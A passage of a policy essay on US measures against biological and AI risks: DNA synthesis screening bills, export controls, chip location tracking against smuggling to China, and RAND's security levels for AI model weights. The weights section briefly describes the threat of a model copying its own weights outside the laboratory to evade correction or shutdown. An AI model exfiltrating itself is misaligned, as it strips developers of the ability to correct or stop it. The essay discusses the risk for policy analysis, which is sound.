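Cotton presents the bill as protecting American industry as well as the public. In a statement quoted in Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), he said that biotechnology was too important to let fall into the wrong hands or "be hamstrung by outdated federal policies". The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, similarly says that the bills it endorses, including S. 3741, will together cement American leadership (NSCEB, 2026).

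Heads of AI companies joined the call for mandatory screening in June, when they signed an open letter to legislators organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The signatories of FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. They warn that a lack of knowledge has kept most would-be attackers from obtaining biological weapons, and that AI may erode this barrier. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also signed, as did a former Secretary of the Navy and a former assistant secretary of defence.

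Some signatories doubt that AI is as dangerous as the company heads believe, including Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Richard Ebright also signed. In 2005 he organised a letter from microbiologists opposing biodefence priorities that took grants away from other research, but screening does not take grants away.

Safety groups have tended to use arguments the government already accepts. ARI (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the president's May 2025 order, the biotechnology commission's report and the White House's own research priorities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the bill for strengthening "national resilience to emerging biological risks" through standards that many leading companies already meet.

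DNA suppliers also have a commercial reason to support a binding screening rule. Gammack says that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning business away, while a competitor that skips it may win the customer. A binding rule removes that competitor's advantage. This makes the suppliers look a little like Yandle's bootleggers, but here their interest mostly aligns with public safety, because a dangerous customer needs only one careless supplier. There is more risk in the details of the rule. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. A large supplier could favour audits that a small one couldn't afford.

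The wording of S. 3741 helps explain this broad support. The bill warns of "foreign adversaries" without naming China, and it never mentions AI. The June letter discusses AI at length but mentions neither China nor a rogue AI, and it states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This is an almost pure case of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement. One practical difference is that the letter asks for mandatory recordkeeping, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check, while the bill doesn't explicitly require recordkeeping.

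### Congress and California

Congress had not passed the bill by 12 November 2026. In August a bipartisan group in the House introduced a related bill, H.R. 10197, which went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so Cotton and Klobuchar would have to reintroduce theirs.

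A less demanding bill has made more progress. In July, the House passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, which supports voluntary standards. In its summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee, which handled the bill, promises stronger biosecurity "without regulation". Legislators can therefore vote for DNA screening without voting to require it. The June letter's signatories want a legal duty to screen, but the House has so far agreed only on the general idea.

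California moved faster, and its Assembly Bill 1864 became law on 30 September. It requires suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis equipment to follow a screening framework if they do business in the state. The bill passed two Assembly committees by 16 votes to none and 12 to none, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1864* (2026).

The May draft of California's law, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026), would have recognised only the September 2024 revision of the federal framework and excluded any successor. The White House replaced that framework in November. The summary in *AB 1864* (2026) by GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service, describes broader wording based on federal laws, regulations or guidance, which should let California's law follow the federal standard as it changes.

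| Measure | Who has to comply | Penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines, to people in the US | Up to $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for companies | Not passed by mid-November 2026 |
| H.R. 3029 | Nobody, as the standards are voluntary | None | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| Federal policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | In full force from October 2027 |
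| AB 1864 | Suppliers and equipment makers doing business in California | Up to $1,000 in the May draft | Became law on 30 September 2026 |

A $1,000 fine would hardly deter a company that stood to lose a large order, although breaking the law could also drive away customers. Gammack welcomed California's effort but warned that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to evade. The June letter also favors a national standard but encourages states to act in the meantime.

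### What AI adds to the danger

Companies and researchers have reached rather different results about how much AI helps beginners. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often surpassed human experts in knowledge of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the same summer that tested whether that knowledge helped people at a laboratory bench. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI or to rely on the internet without it. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

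Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect. A standard 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling them. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

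The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about current models, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked. The June letter notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but it calls the evidence on present danger "genuinely mixed". Answering questions is a different skill from keeping cells alive in a dish, and no similar trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

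There are reasons to screen orders however this dispute is settled. If AI gives more people the necessary knowledge, control over materials matters more because it is one of the remaining barriers. If AI helps very little, suppliers will still have a reason to keep DNA from the few people who already have the skills. Better evidence would help more in deciding how much to spend on screening than in deciding whether to require it.

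### Competition with China and restraint at home

Hawks who want America to beat China in biotechnology might have reason to resist new rules, and S. 3741 itself warns that the country could lose its lead. But screening is a small burden on honest researchers, and the bill would apply the same rule to Chinese and American suppliers in the American market. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening everywhere to keep their American customers, which would spread the practice without a treaty.

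Sales abroad are harder to agree on. NTI wants the law to cover orders from foreign as well as American customers, since a pathogen made overseas could still reach the United States. A hawk may reply that this would leave American suppliers competing overseas with Chinese companies that don't have to screen. Some hawks also have a concern that even perfect screening wouldn't address. In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the FBI and the director of national intelligence about GenScript Biotechnology, a DNA supplier with ties to China, because it was concerned about the company's work with American businesses.

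Limits on research require a bigger sacrifice than DNA screening does. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with potentially serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that the same policy forbids certain collaborations with countries and institutions of concern. The policy gives hawks tighter limits on foreign partners and people worried about laboratory accidents a ban on some of the riskiest work. But it stops American projects while Chinese ones can continue. A hawk who thinks such research helps a country prepare for an attack might accept DNA screening and still oppose this policy.

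Congress's other biotechnology bills show what hawks want besides screening. In August, Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced an investment bill to keep the industry from moving to China (Bergeson 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*). In September, another bipartisan group proposed that the government's cybersecurity agency do more to protect biotechnology companies and genetic data (Starks 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber defenses for biotech*). Neither conflicts with a DNA screening bill, but all three need time in Congress, and a hawk might reasonably put the other two first.

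### Money for enforcement and preparedness

Suppliers would pay for most of the screening, but the government still has to check their work. S. 3741 gives the Commerce Department and NIST a long list of duties and no money for them. NIST's work under the November policy is likewise "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the new American rules, says that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the policy real progress but doubted whether that funding would arrive. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to give biosafety officers at research institutions much more work too.

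This could become a serious weakness, because suppliers need NIST-verified software to be certified. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the rule or leave researchers with few lawful places to buy DNA.

As introduced, H.R. 3029 allowed NIST $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030, or $25 million in all, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The money was to come from funds that Congress had already authorised for NIST's laboratories. The House later replaced the bill's whole text, so the bill may no longer include this sum. The annual $5 million is about 0.04% of the $12.9 billion that Watson and Watson counted for federal health security in 2017.

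Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but told reporters that it is only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. Screening can't stop a natural outbreak or an attack that gets past it, so surveillance is still needed to detect the disease early, and hospitals and vaccines to limit the harm.

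S. 3741 funds none of these, and the June letter doesn't ask Congress for money, which probably made it easier to sign. A letter requesting $5 billion for vaccines and outbreak detection might have drawn a very different list of signatories.

### When export controls obstruct safety testing

Some of the export controls that hawks favour hamper the people who test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that sharing controlled information with a foreigner counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same American office. An American may therefore need government permission to show a Canadian colleague certain test results.

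The Commerce Department controls biological information with civilian and military uses. It often requires no licence to share this information with nationals of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department controls information about agents designed or modified for military use and requires permission to share it with almost any foreigner. Even its usual exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. A first permit from either department can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish testing within weeks.

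A company can wait for the permit and let competitors release first, or it can test with Americans only and lose some of the best specialists. If it goes ahead without permission, it risks prosecution. Another rule bars Americans from knowingly assisting the development of biological weapons anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues think it shouldn't apply to honest safety tests, but they want the Commerce Department to say so, because researchers may avoid useful work for fear of prison.

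OpenAI raised the problem with the White House in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, and Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify any test that a company cancelled because of the rules. Even so, the permit times do seem to conflict with testing schedules. The team that found and helped fix the flaws in DNA screening included experts in Switzerland and Britain, the kind of collaboration that these rules can slow down.

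Scrapping the controls would be a mistake, though, because they give companies a good reason to test models carefully before release. If a released model gave controlled information to a foreign user, the company might have broken export law. Bloomfield and colleagues instead propose clear guidance, faster licences and a narrow exemption for approved testers from low-risk countries, with background checks and audits. Many hawks could probably accept that, since it would still keep the information from Chinese nationals. Loss-of-control advocates who want Chinese scientists to help test dangerous models would need another arrangement.

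## Tracking advanced chips and restricting their export

Export controls divide the two camps much less when they apply to computer chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design or make. Hawks want to keep these chips from China, because a country without them will struggle to build powerful AI or use it militarily. Loss-of-control advocates want fewer developers at the frontier, since a small group is easier to regulate or bring into an agreement. They also want a way to check compliance with any future limit on AI training. Inspectors can do this more easily by counting chips than by tracking software, which people can copy and hide.

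American rules already ban the export of the most powerful chips to China, but some are still smuggled in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The estimate is bound to be rough because smugglers hide their sales.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, now accepts that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology. He blamed a long chain of resale that ended with "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times,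 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

### Checking location by signal delay

Location verification means technical or physical checks that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. The best-known technical method relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

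That time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and the equipment along the way adds delay. A smuggler who relays the message through other computers only makes the chip look farther away.

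Whether 1,000 km is close enough depends on where the server is. Hainan, the nearest part of China where anyone could plausibly hide a data centre, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules China out. But the Chinese border is only about 800 km from Bangkok, so a server there would need a reply within 8 milliseconds. A determined smuggler might also send the signal by radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 km a second. A 10-millisecond reply could then come from up to 1,500 km away, which would still rule out China for a server in Singapore but not for one in Bangkok.

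A slow reply is harder to interpret. A chip held by an honest customer 500 km away might take 30 milliseconds to answer over a poor connection, which would show only that the chip is within 3,000 km. A reply that slow is a reason to send an inspector, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

Smugglers could also disconnect the chip. The server would show that the chip was missing but not where it was, and the chip would still work for its new owner. A chip that shut itself down after missing a check would solve this, but that is a kill switch, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents the lack of one as an advantage of location verification. Without one, the penalty has to fall on whoever lost the chip.

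| Check | What it can establish | How a smuggler could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Company's written assurance | Where the buyer promised to keep the chips | Lie, or resell the chips |
| Audit or inspection | That the chips were there on the day | Refuse entry, or move the chips afterwards |
| Signal delay | That a chip was within a certain distance when it replied | Disconnect the chip, or extract its secret key |

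Written assurances are easy to obtain, but an honest buyer can still resell to a dishonest one. Inspections are more reliable, but chips can be moved after the inspector leaves. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after its inspectors could not check some shipments. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had earlier claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some of the chips have since reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the Justice Department is investigating.

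Signal checks are useful because they can happen every day and the key stays with the chip however often the chip changes hands. They work best alongside inspections, which can then focus on chips that have stopped responding or responded slowly.

None of these checks reveals who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued a rule on such rentals, effective 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip capacity,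 which equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November, the day before Huang began testifying to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would track many of its overseas customers' chips itself. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software.

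TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers sends data to an online service run by Nvidia. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but can't provide that confirmation. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will check locations during audits, although EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delay.

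Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Smugglers may have taken more than that to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't said what will happen to customers who refuse. Sellers have a reason to be lenient with large customers, which is one argument for requiring tracking by law.

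### Three bills and a defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, who later co-sponsored the DNA screening bill, introduced U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. His bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had moved a chip, passed it to a different user or tampered with it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced a House version later that month with members of both parties.

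Another proposal that year, the GAIN AI Act, came closer to becoming law. It would have made chip sellers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. Senators put it in their draft of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators dropped it, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Weeks later, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

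Supporters tried again in 2026 with three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three by large margins, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more power over other sales | 42 to 2, on 21 January |
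| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad | 42 to 0, on 26 March |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China | 36 to 8, on 22 April |

The administration helped with AI OVERWATCH even though the bill would limit the president's freedom to approve sales. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had based his version partly on the administration's technical advice, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, praised the compromise. The Chip Security Act gained urgency a week before the committee's vote, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, a case reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

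The bills passed committee easily but did not become law, so their sponsors turned to the NDAA for 2027. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on their version, which was not enough to proceed, and on 22 July the House passed a different version by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. By November the Senate's version contained all three chip bills.

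Two events that month strengthened the sponsors' position. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Hakeem Jeffries, who expected to become Speaker of the House, promised to work for the chip provisions. Huang also admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Huang stepped away from his job for 11 days, and Nvidia lost much of its influence in Congress while negotiators were settling the bill.

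House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, shortly before questioning Huang. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law. They seem to have got this far more because of the scandal than because of any new argument about AI.

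### What supporters say in public

In its endorsement of the Chip Security Act, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls smuggling an urgent gap in national security and says that diverted chips have powered Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Although the group could be expected to bring up loss of control, it doesn't mention runaway AI, a treaty or the number of frontier developers.

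Three conservative groups made much the same argument in August, when Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, which co-organised the June letter on DNA screening, wrote to House Republican leaders to support all three chip bills. They called American dominance in advanced chips essential to security and said it was "dangerous and shortsighted" to sell an adversary the means to challenge it, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Heritage Action Joins Letter Urging AI Protections Against China* (2026). Mast was blunter, saying "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

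Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also backed DNA screening, makes the case in similar terms. Its president, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, warned that gaps in export controls were letting competitors "challenge America's lead" (Rocco, *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*). ARI had earlier joined former national-security officials and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, in a letter supporting the GAIN AI Act. Carson argued that selling chips to American laboratories first would help them develop the best AI (MacKenzie, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

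This goes further than Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, because one camp has publicly adopted the other's reasons. These groups may sincerely fear China, or they may have chosen the argument most likely to win Republican votes. Either way, legislators who hear only about smuggling have little reason to keep bill provisions useful mainly for verifying a treaty.

Warren is an exception. At the December hearing, Scott said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that America could not afford to lose. Warren, speaking next, said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." She then argued that Americans opposed giving their country's technology to China's military, whatever their views on AI regulation. Scott and Warren disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but they support the same three bills.

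### The case against the controls

Huang's main argument is that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei, the Chinese technology company, a protected home market. Huawei could use the income to improve its chips and then sell them around the world. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case for selling China a less powerful Nvidia chip. People who want America to win the AI race can therefore oppose export controls for hawkish reasons.

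Huawei may not be able to make enough chips to fill the gap, which weakens this argument. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines to make advanced processors. Only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many silicon wafers to make the same number of usable chips. A protected market helps Huawei less while it has so few chips to sell, though that could change if Chinese chipmaking tools improve.

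Nvidia and other members of an industry group also said that chip tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. Nvidia's own announcement on 30 November makes it hard to maintain that tracking might be impossible. The claim that it is untested is more reasonable, because most customers who install Fleet Intelligence have no wish to defeat it. Its success with them is weak evidence of how it would perform against smugglers with the money and expertise to attack it.

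The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave the authorities a way to read private messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it. The comparison would suit a chip that officials could switch off remotely. It fits signal-delay checks less well, because the chip only has to sign a number and gives nobody access to the customer's data. But any program that answers messages from outside can have flaws, and a central record of every advanced chip's location would attract spies.

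The MATCH Act has the most serious opposition, because much of its cost would fall on allies. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto silicon, earned 19 per cent of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026. Some American and Japanese toolmakers depend on China even more, and sales to China help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead. The restrictions would also affect older chips for cars and household electronics. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of one common type of these chips.

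Mast replies in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make advanced chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. Both sides could be right, since the controls might hold China back for several years and also encourage it to build its own tools. Negotiators made one concession to the toolmakers, who will now be able to service restricted machines already in China if they get American permission. An earlier version of the bill would have banned this.

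In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) objected to putting chip controls in the defence bill, arguing that this would harm the industry.

### Whether chip controls slow the race

The two camps could eventually disagree about how the United States should use its lead. If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and chip controls widen the gap to 18 months, the United States could pause for a year to make its systems safer and still be six months ahead. Without the controls, the same pause would leave it six months behind, which no hawk would accept. For loss-of-control advocates who want a slower pace, this is the best argument for export controls.

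But American companies could just as easily use the extra year to build more powerful systems. None of the three bills would require them to slow down. The GAIN AI Act might even have sped them up by giving them first claim on scarce chips. AI OVERWATCH keeps part of that idea. American Compass says it would block certain sales that reduced the computing power available in the United States.

The controls could also push China to compete harder. Beijing has denounced the plan to add the three bills to the NDAA as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). Chinese companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls may have contributed to that rise, but China was subsidising its toolmakers throughout the period and might have made much of this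 progress anyway.

The controls will probably slow Chinese developers for a few years, unless China can compensate by renting chips abroad or stealing finished models. Whether the controls slow the race as a whole depends on what American developers do in the meantime, and the two camps have not agreed on that.

### Tracking chips under a treaty

Location verification could help to enforce an agreement with China, but the Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips, not those in American data centres, where many of the most advanced models run. China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that let Washington monitor chips in China but gave Beijing no way to check those in America. The hawks who wrote the act to protect American technology might not agree to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

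Inspectors would also need to know what each chip was doing. A chip in an approved building might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, and signal delay can't distinguish between the two. Nor would it reveal a rogue AI running on chips that had never left their approved location. Cotton's original bill would have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification", or ways to check what kind of job a chip is performing. This may have been the most valuable provision for loss-of-control advocates, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's endorsement doesn't mention it. The study would also have covered ways to alter how smuggled chips work, which comes close to the kill switch that the endorsement calls unnecessary.

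Chips that China makes for itself would be harder still to verify. Nvidia can give each of its chips a secret key, but Huawei has no reason to build one in for American inspectors. If export bans push China towards its own chips, outsiders could identify fewer of the chips covered by a future treaty. A loss-of-control advocate might therefore prefer to let China buy a limited number of tracked chips, which a hawk would see as arming a rival. Cotton's bill suggested a milder version of this compromise, in which better security could allow larger shipments to more countries, but it was referring to allies and partners.

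The MATCH Act could reduce this problem if it worked, because China would be unable to make advanced chips and would have to buy them abroad, where sellers could add tracking. But AI OVERWATCH would stop American companies from selling China their best chips, so the two acts together are designed to leave China with as little computing power as possible. That suits hawks, but it suits loss-of-control advocates only if they think a weaker China is more likely to negotiate.

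### Deadlines, inspections and money

The Chip Security Act seems to have become less demanding since Cotton introduced it. His version required chips to be "outfitted with" location verification and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the rule. A July 2025 draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and said "secured by" instead, which might permit a device or program outside the chip. Eastland describes the December 2026 version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Depending on the final wording and how the Commerce Department interprets it, a company might be able to comply by keeping good inventory records and occasionally inspecting its customers.

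If smuggling continued at the rate estimated for 2024, about 69,000 chips would reach China in 180 days and 140,000 in a year, so the longer deadline could let through about 71,000 more. Cotton's version also applied only to chips that someone was about to export or transfer within a foreign country, so chips already in China would stay untracked.

Even if chipmakers paid for the tracking, BIS would still have to follow up when a chip went missing. The White House requested $215 million more for the bureau in 2027, which is only 3 to 4 per cent of the estimated value of the chips smuggled in 2024. ARI supports the request and says the public does too, although the poll results it cites are about lethal weapons and government surveillance.

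Attaching the three bills to the NDAA doesn't provide this money, because Congress funds BIS through a separate spending bill. The two camps could therefore win their legal requirement while the bureau still lacks the staff to enforce it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved two other measures that might help. One would station more export control officers abroad (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The other, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report smuggling.

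Enforcement also depends on whether the government wants to find smugglers. Warren told the December hearing that the Commerce Department had reportedly silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. If that is true, a bigger budget would not have helped them.

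## Protecting AI laboratories and model weights

A Chinese company that stole a finished American model would need far fewer advanced chips than one that trained its own. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes what a thief would gain. Training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. For the price of training GPT-4 once, a thief could have had it write almost 12 trillion words.

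The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could not get the copy back. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

Hawks usually worry that a foreign intelligence service will steal model weights. Loss-of-control advocates also worry that a model will copy its own weights to computers outside the laboratory, where its developers could no longer correct it or switch it off. *Securing AI from exfiltration* (multipliercg) lists both dangers. Each camp has some reason to care about the other's concern, because a stolen model may end up with people who take fewer precautions, and a model that escaped to a poorly guarded server would be easy for a foreign state to copy.

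### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers each level should stop. The table's last column gives the number of independent layers of protection RAND recommends, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Layers |
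|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Few copies, restricted ways of using the weights | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | 4 |
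| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

RAND was less confident about the top of the scale. It said an SL4 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but that this could only "plausibly" be claimed for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought some of the measures it requires might take five years to develop. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

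All of these attackers are human. A model trying to copy itself is hard to place on the scale, because it may have the skills of a professional hacker and the access of an employee.

### Where laboratories stand

Laboratories do not publish their security level. The speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was one person's guess, and laboratories may have improved since.

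Their public commitments were no more reassuring. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also found that OpenAI had promised no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo is judging the companies by his own scale, since he was the first author of the RAND report, but SL2 isn't meant to stop even a disgruntled employee.

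The best evidence from 2026 is a plan for what laboratories still need to build. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The draft also lists gaps in current hardware. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and the manufacturers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

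Security measures cannot contain a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. According to multipliercg, most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are completely open. Tighter American security therefore protects mainly against theft from America.

### Isolated networks and slow exits

The SL5 draft places a laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept on this network in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single facility and runs only code that has passed testing and carries an authorised digital signature. The laboratory vets its staff at five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights.

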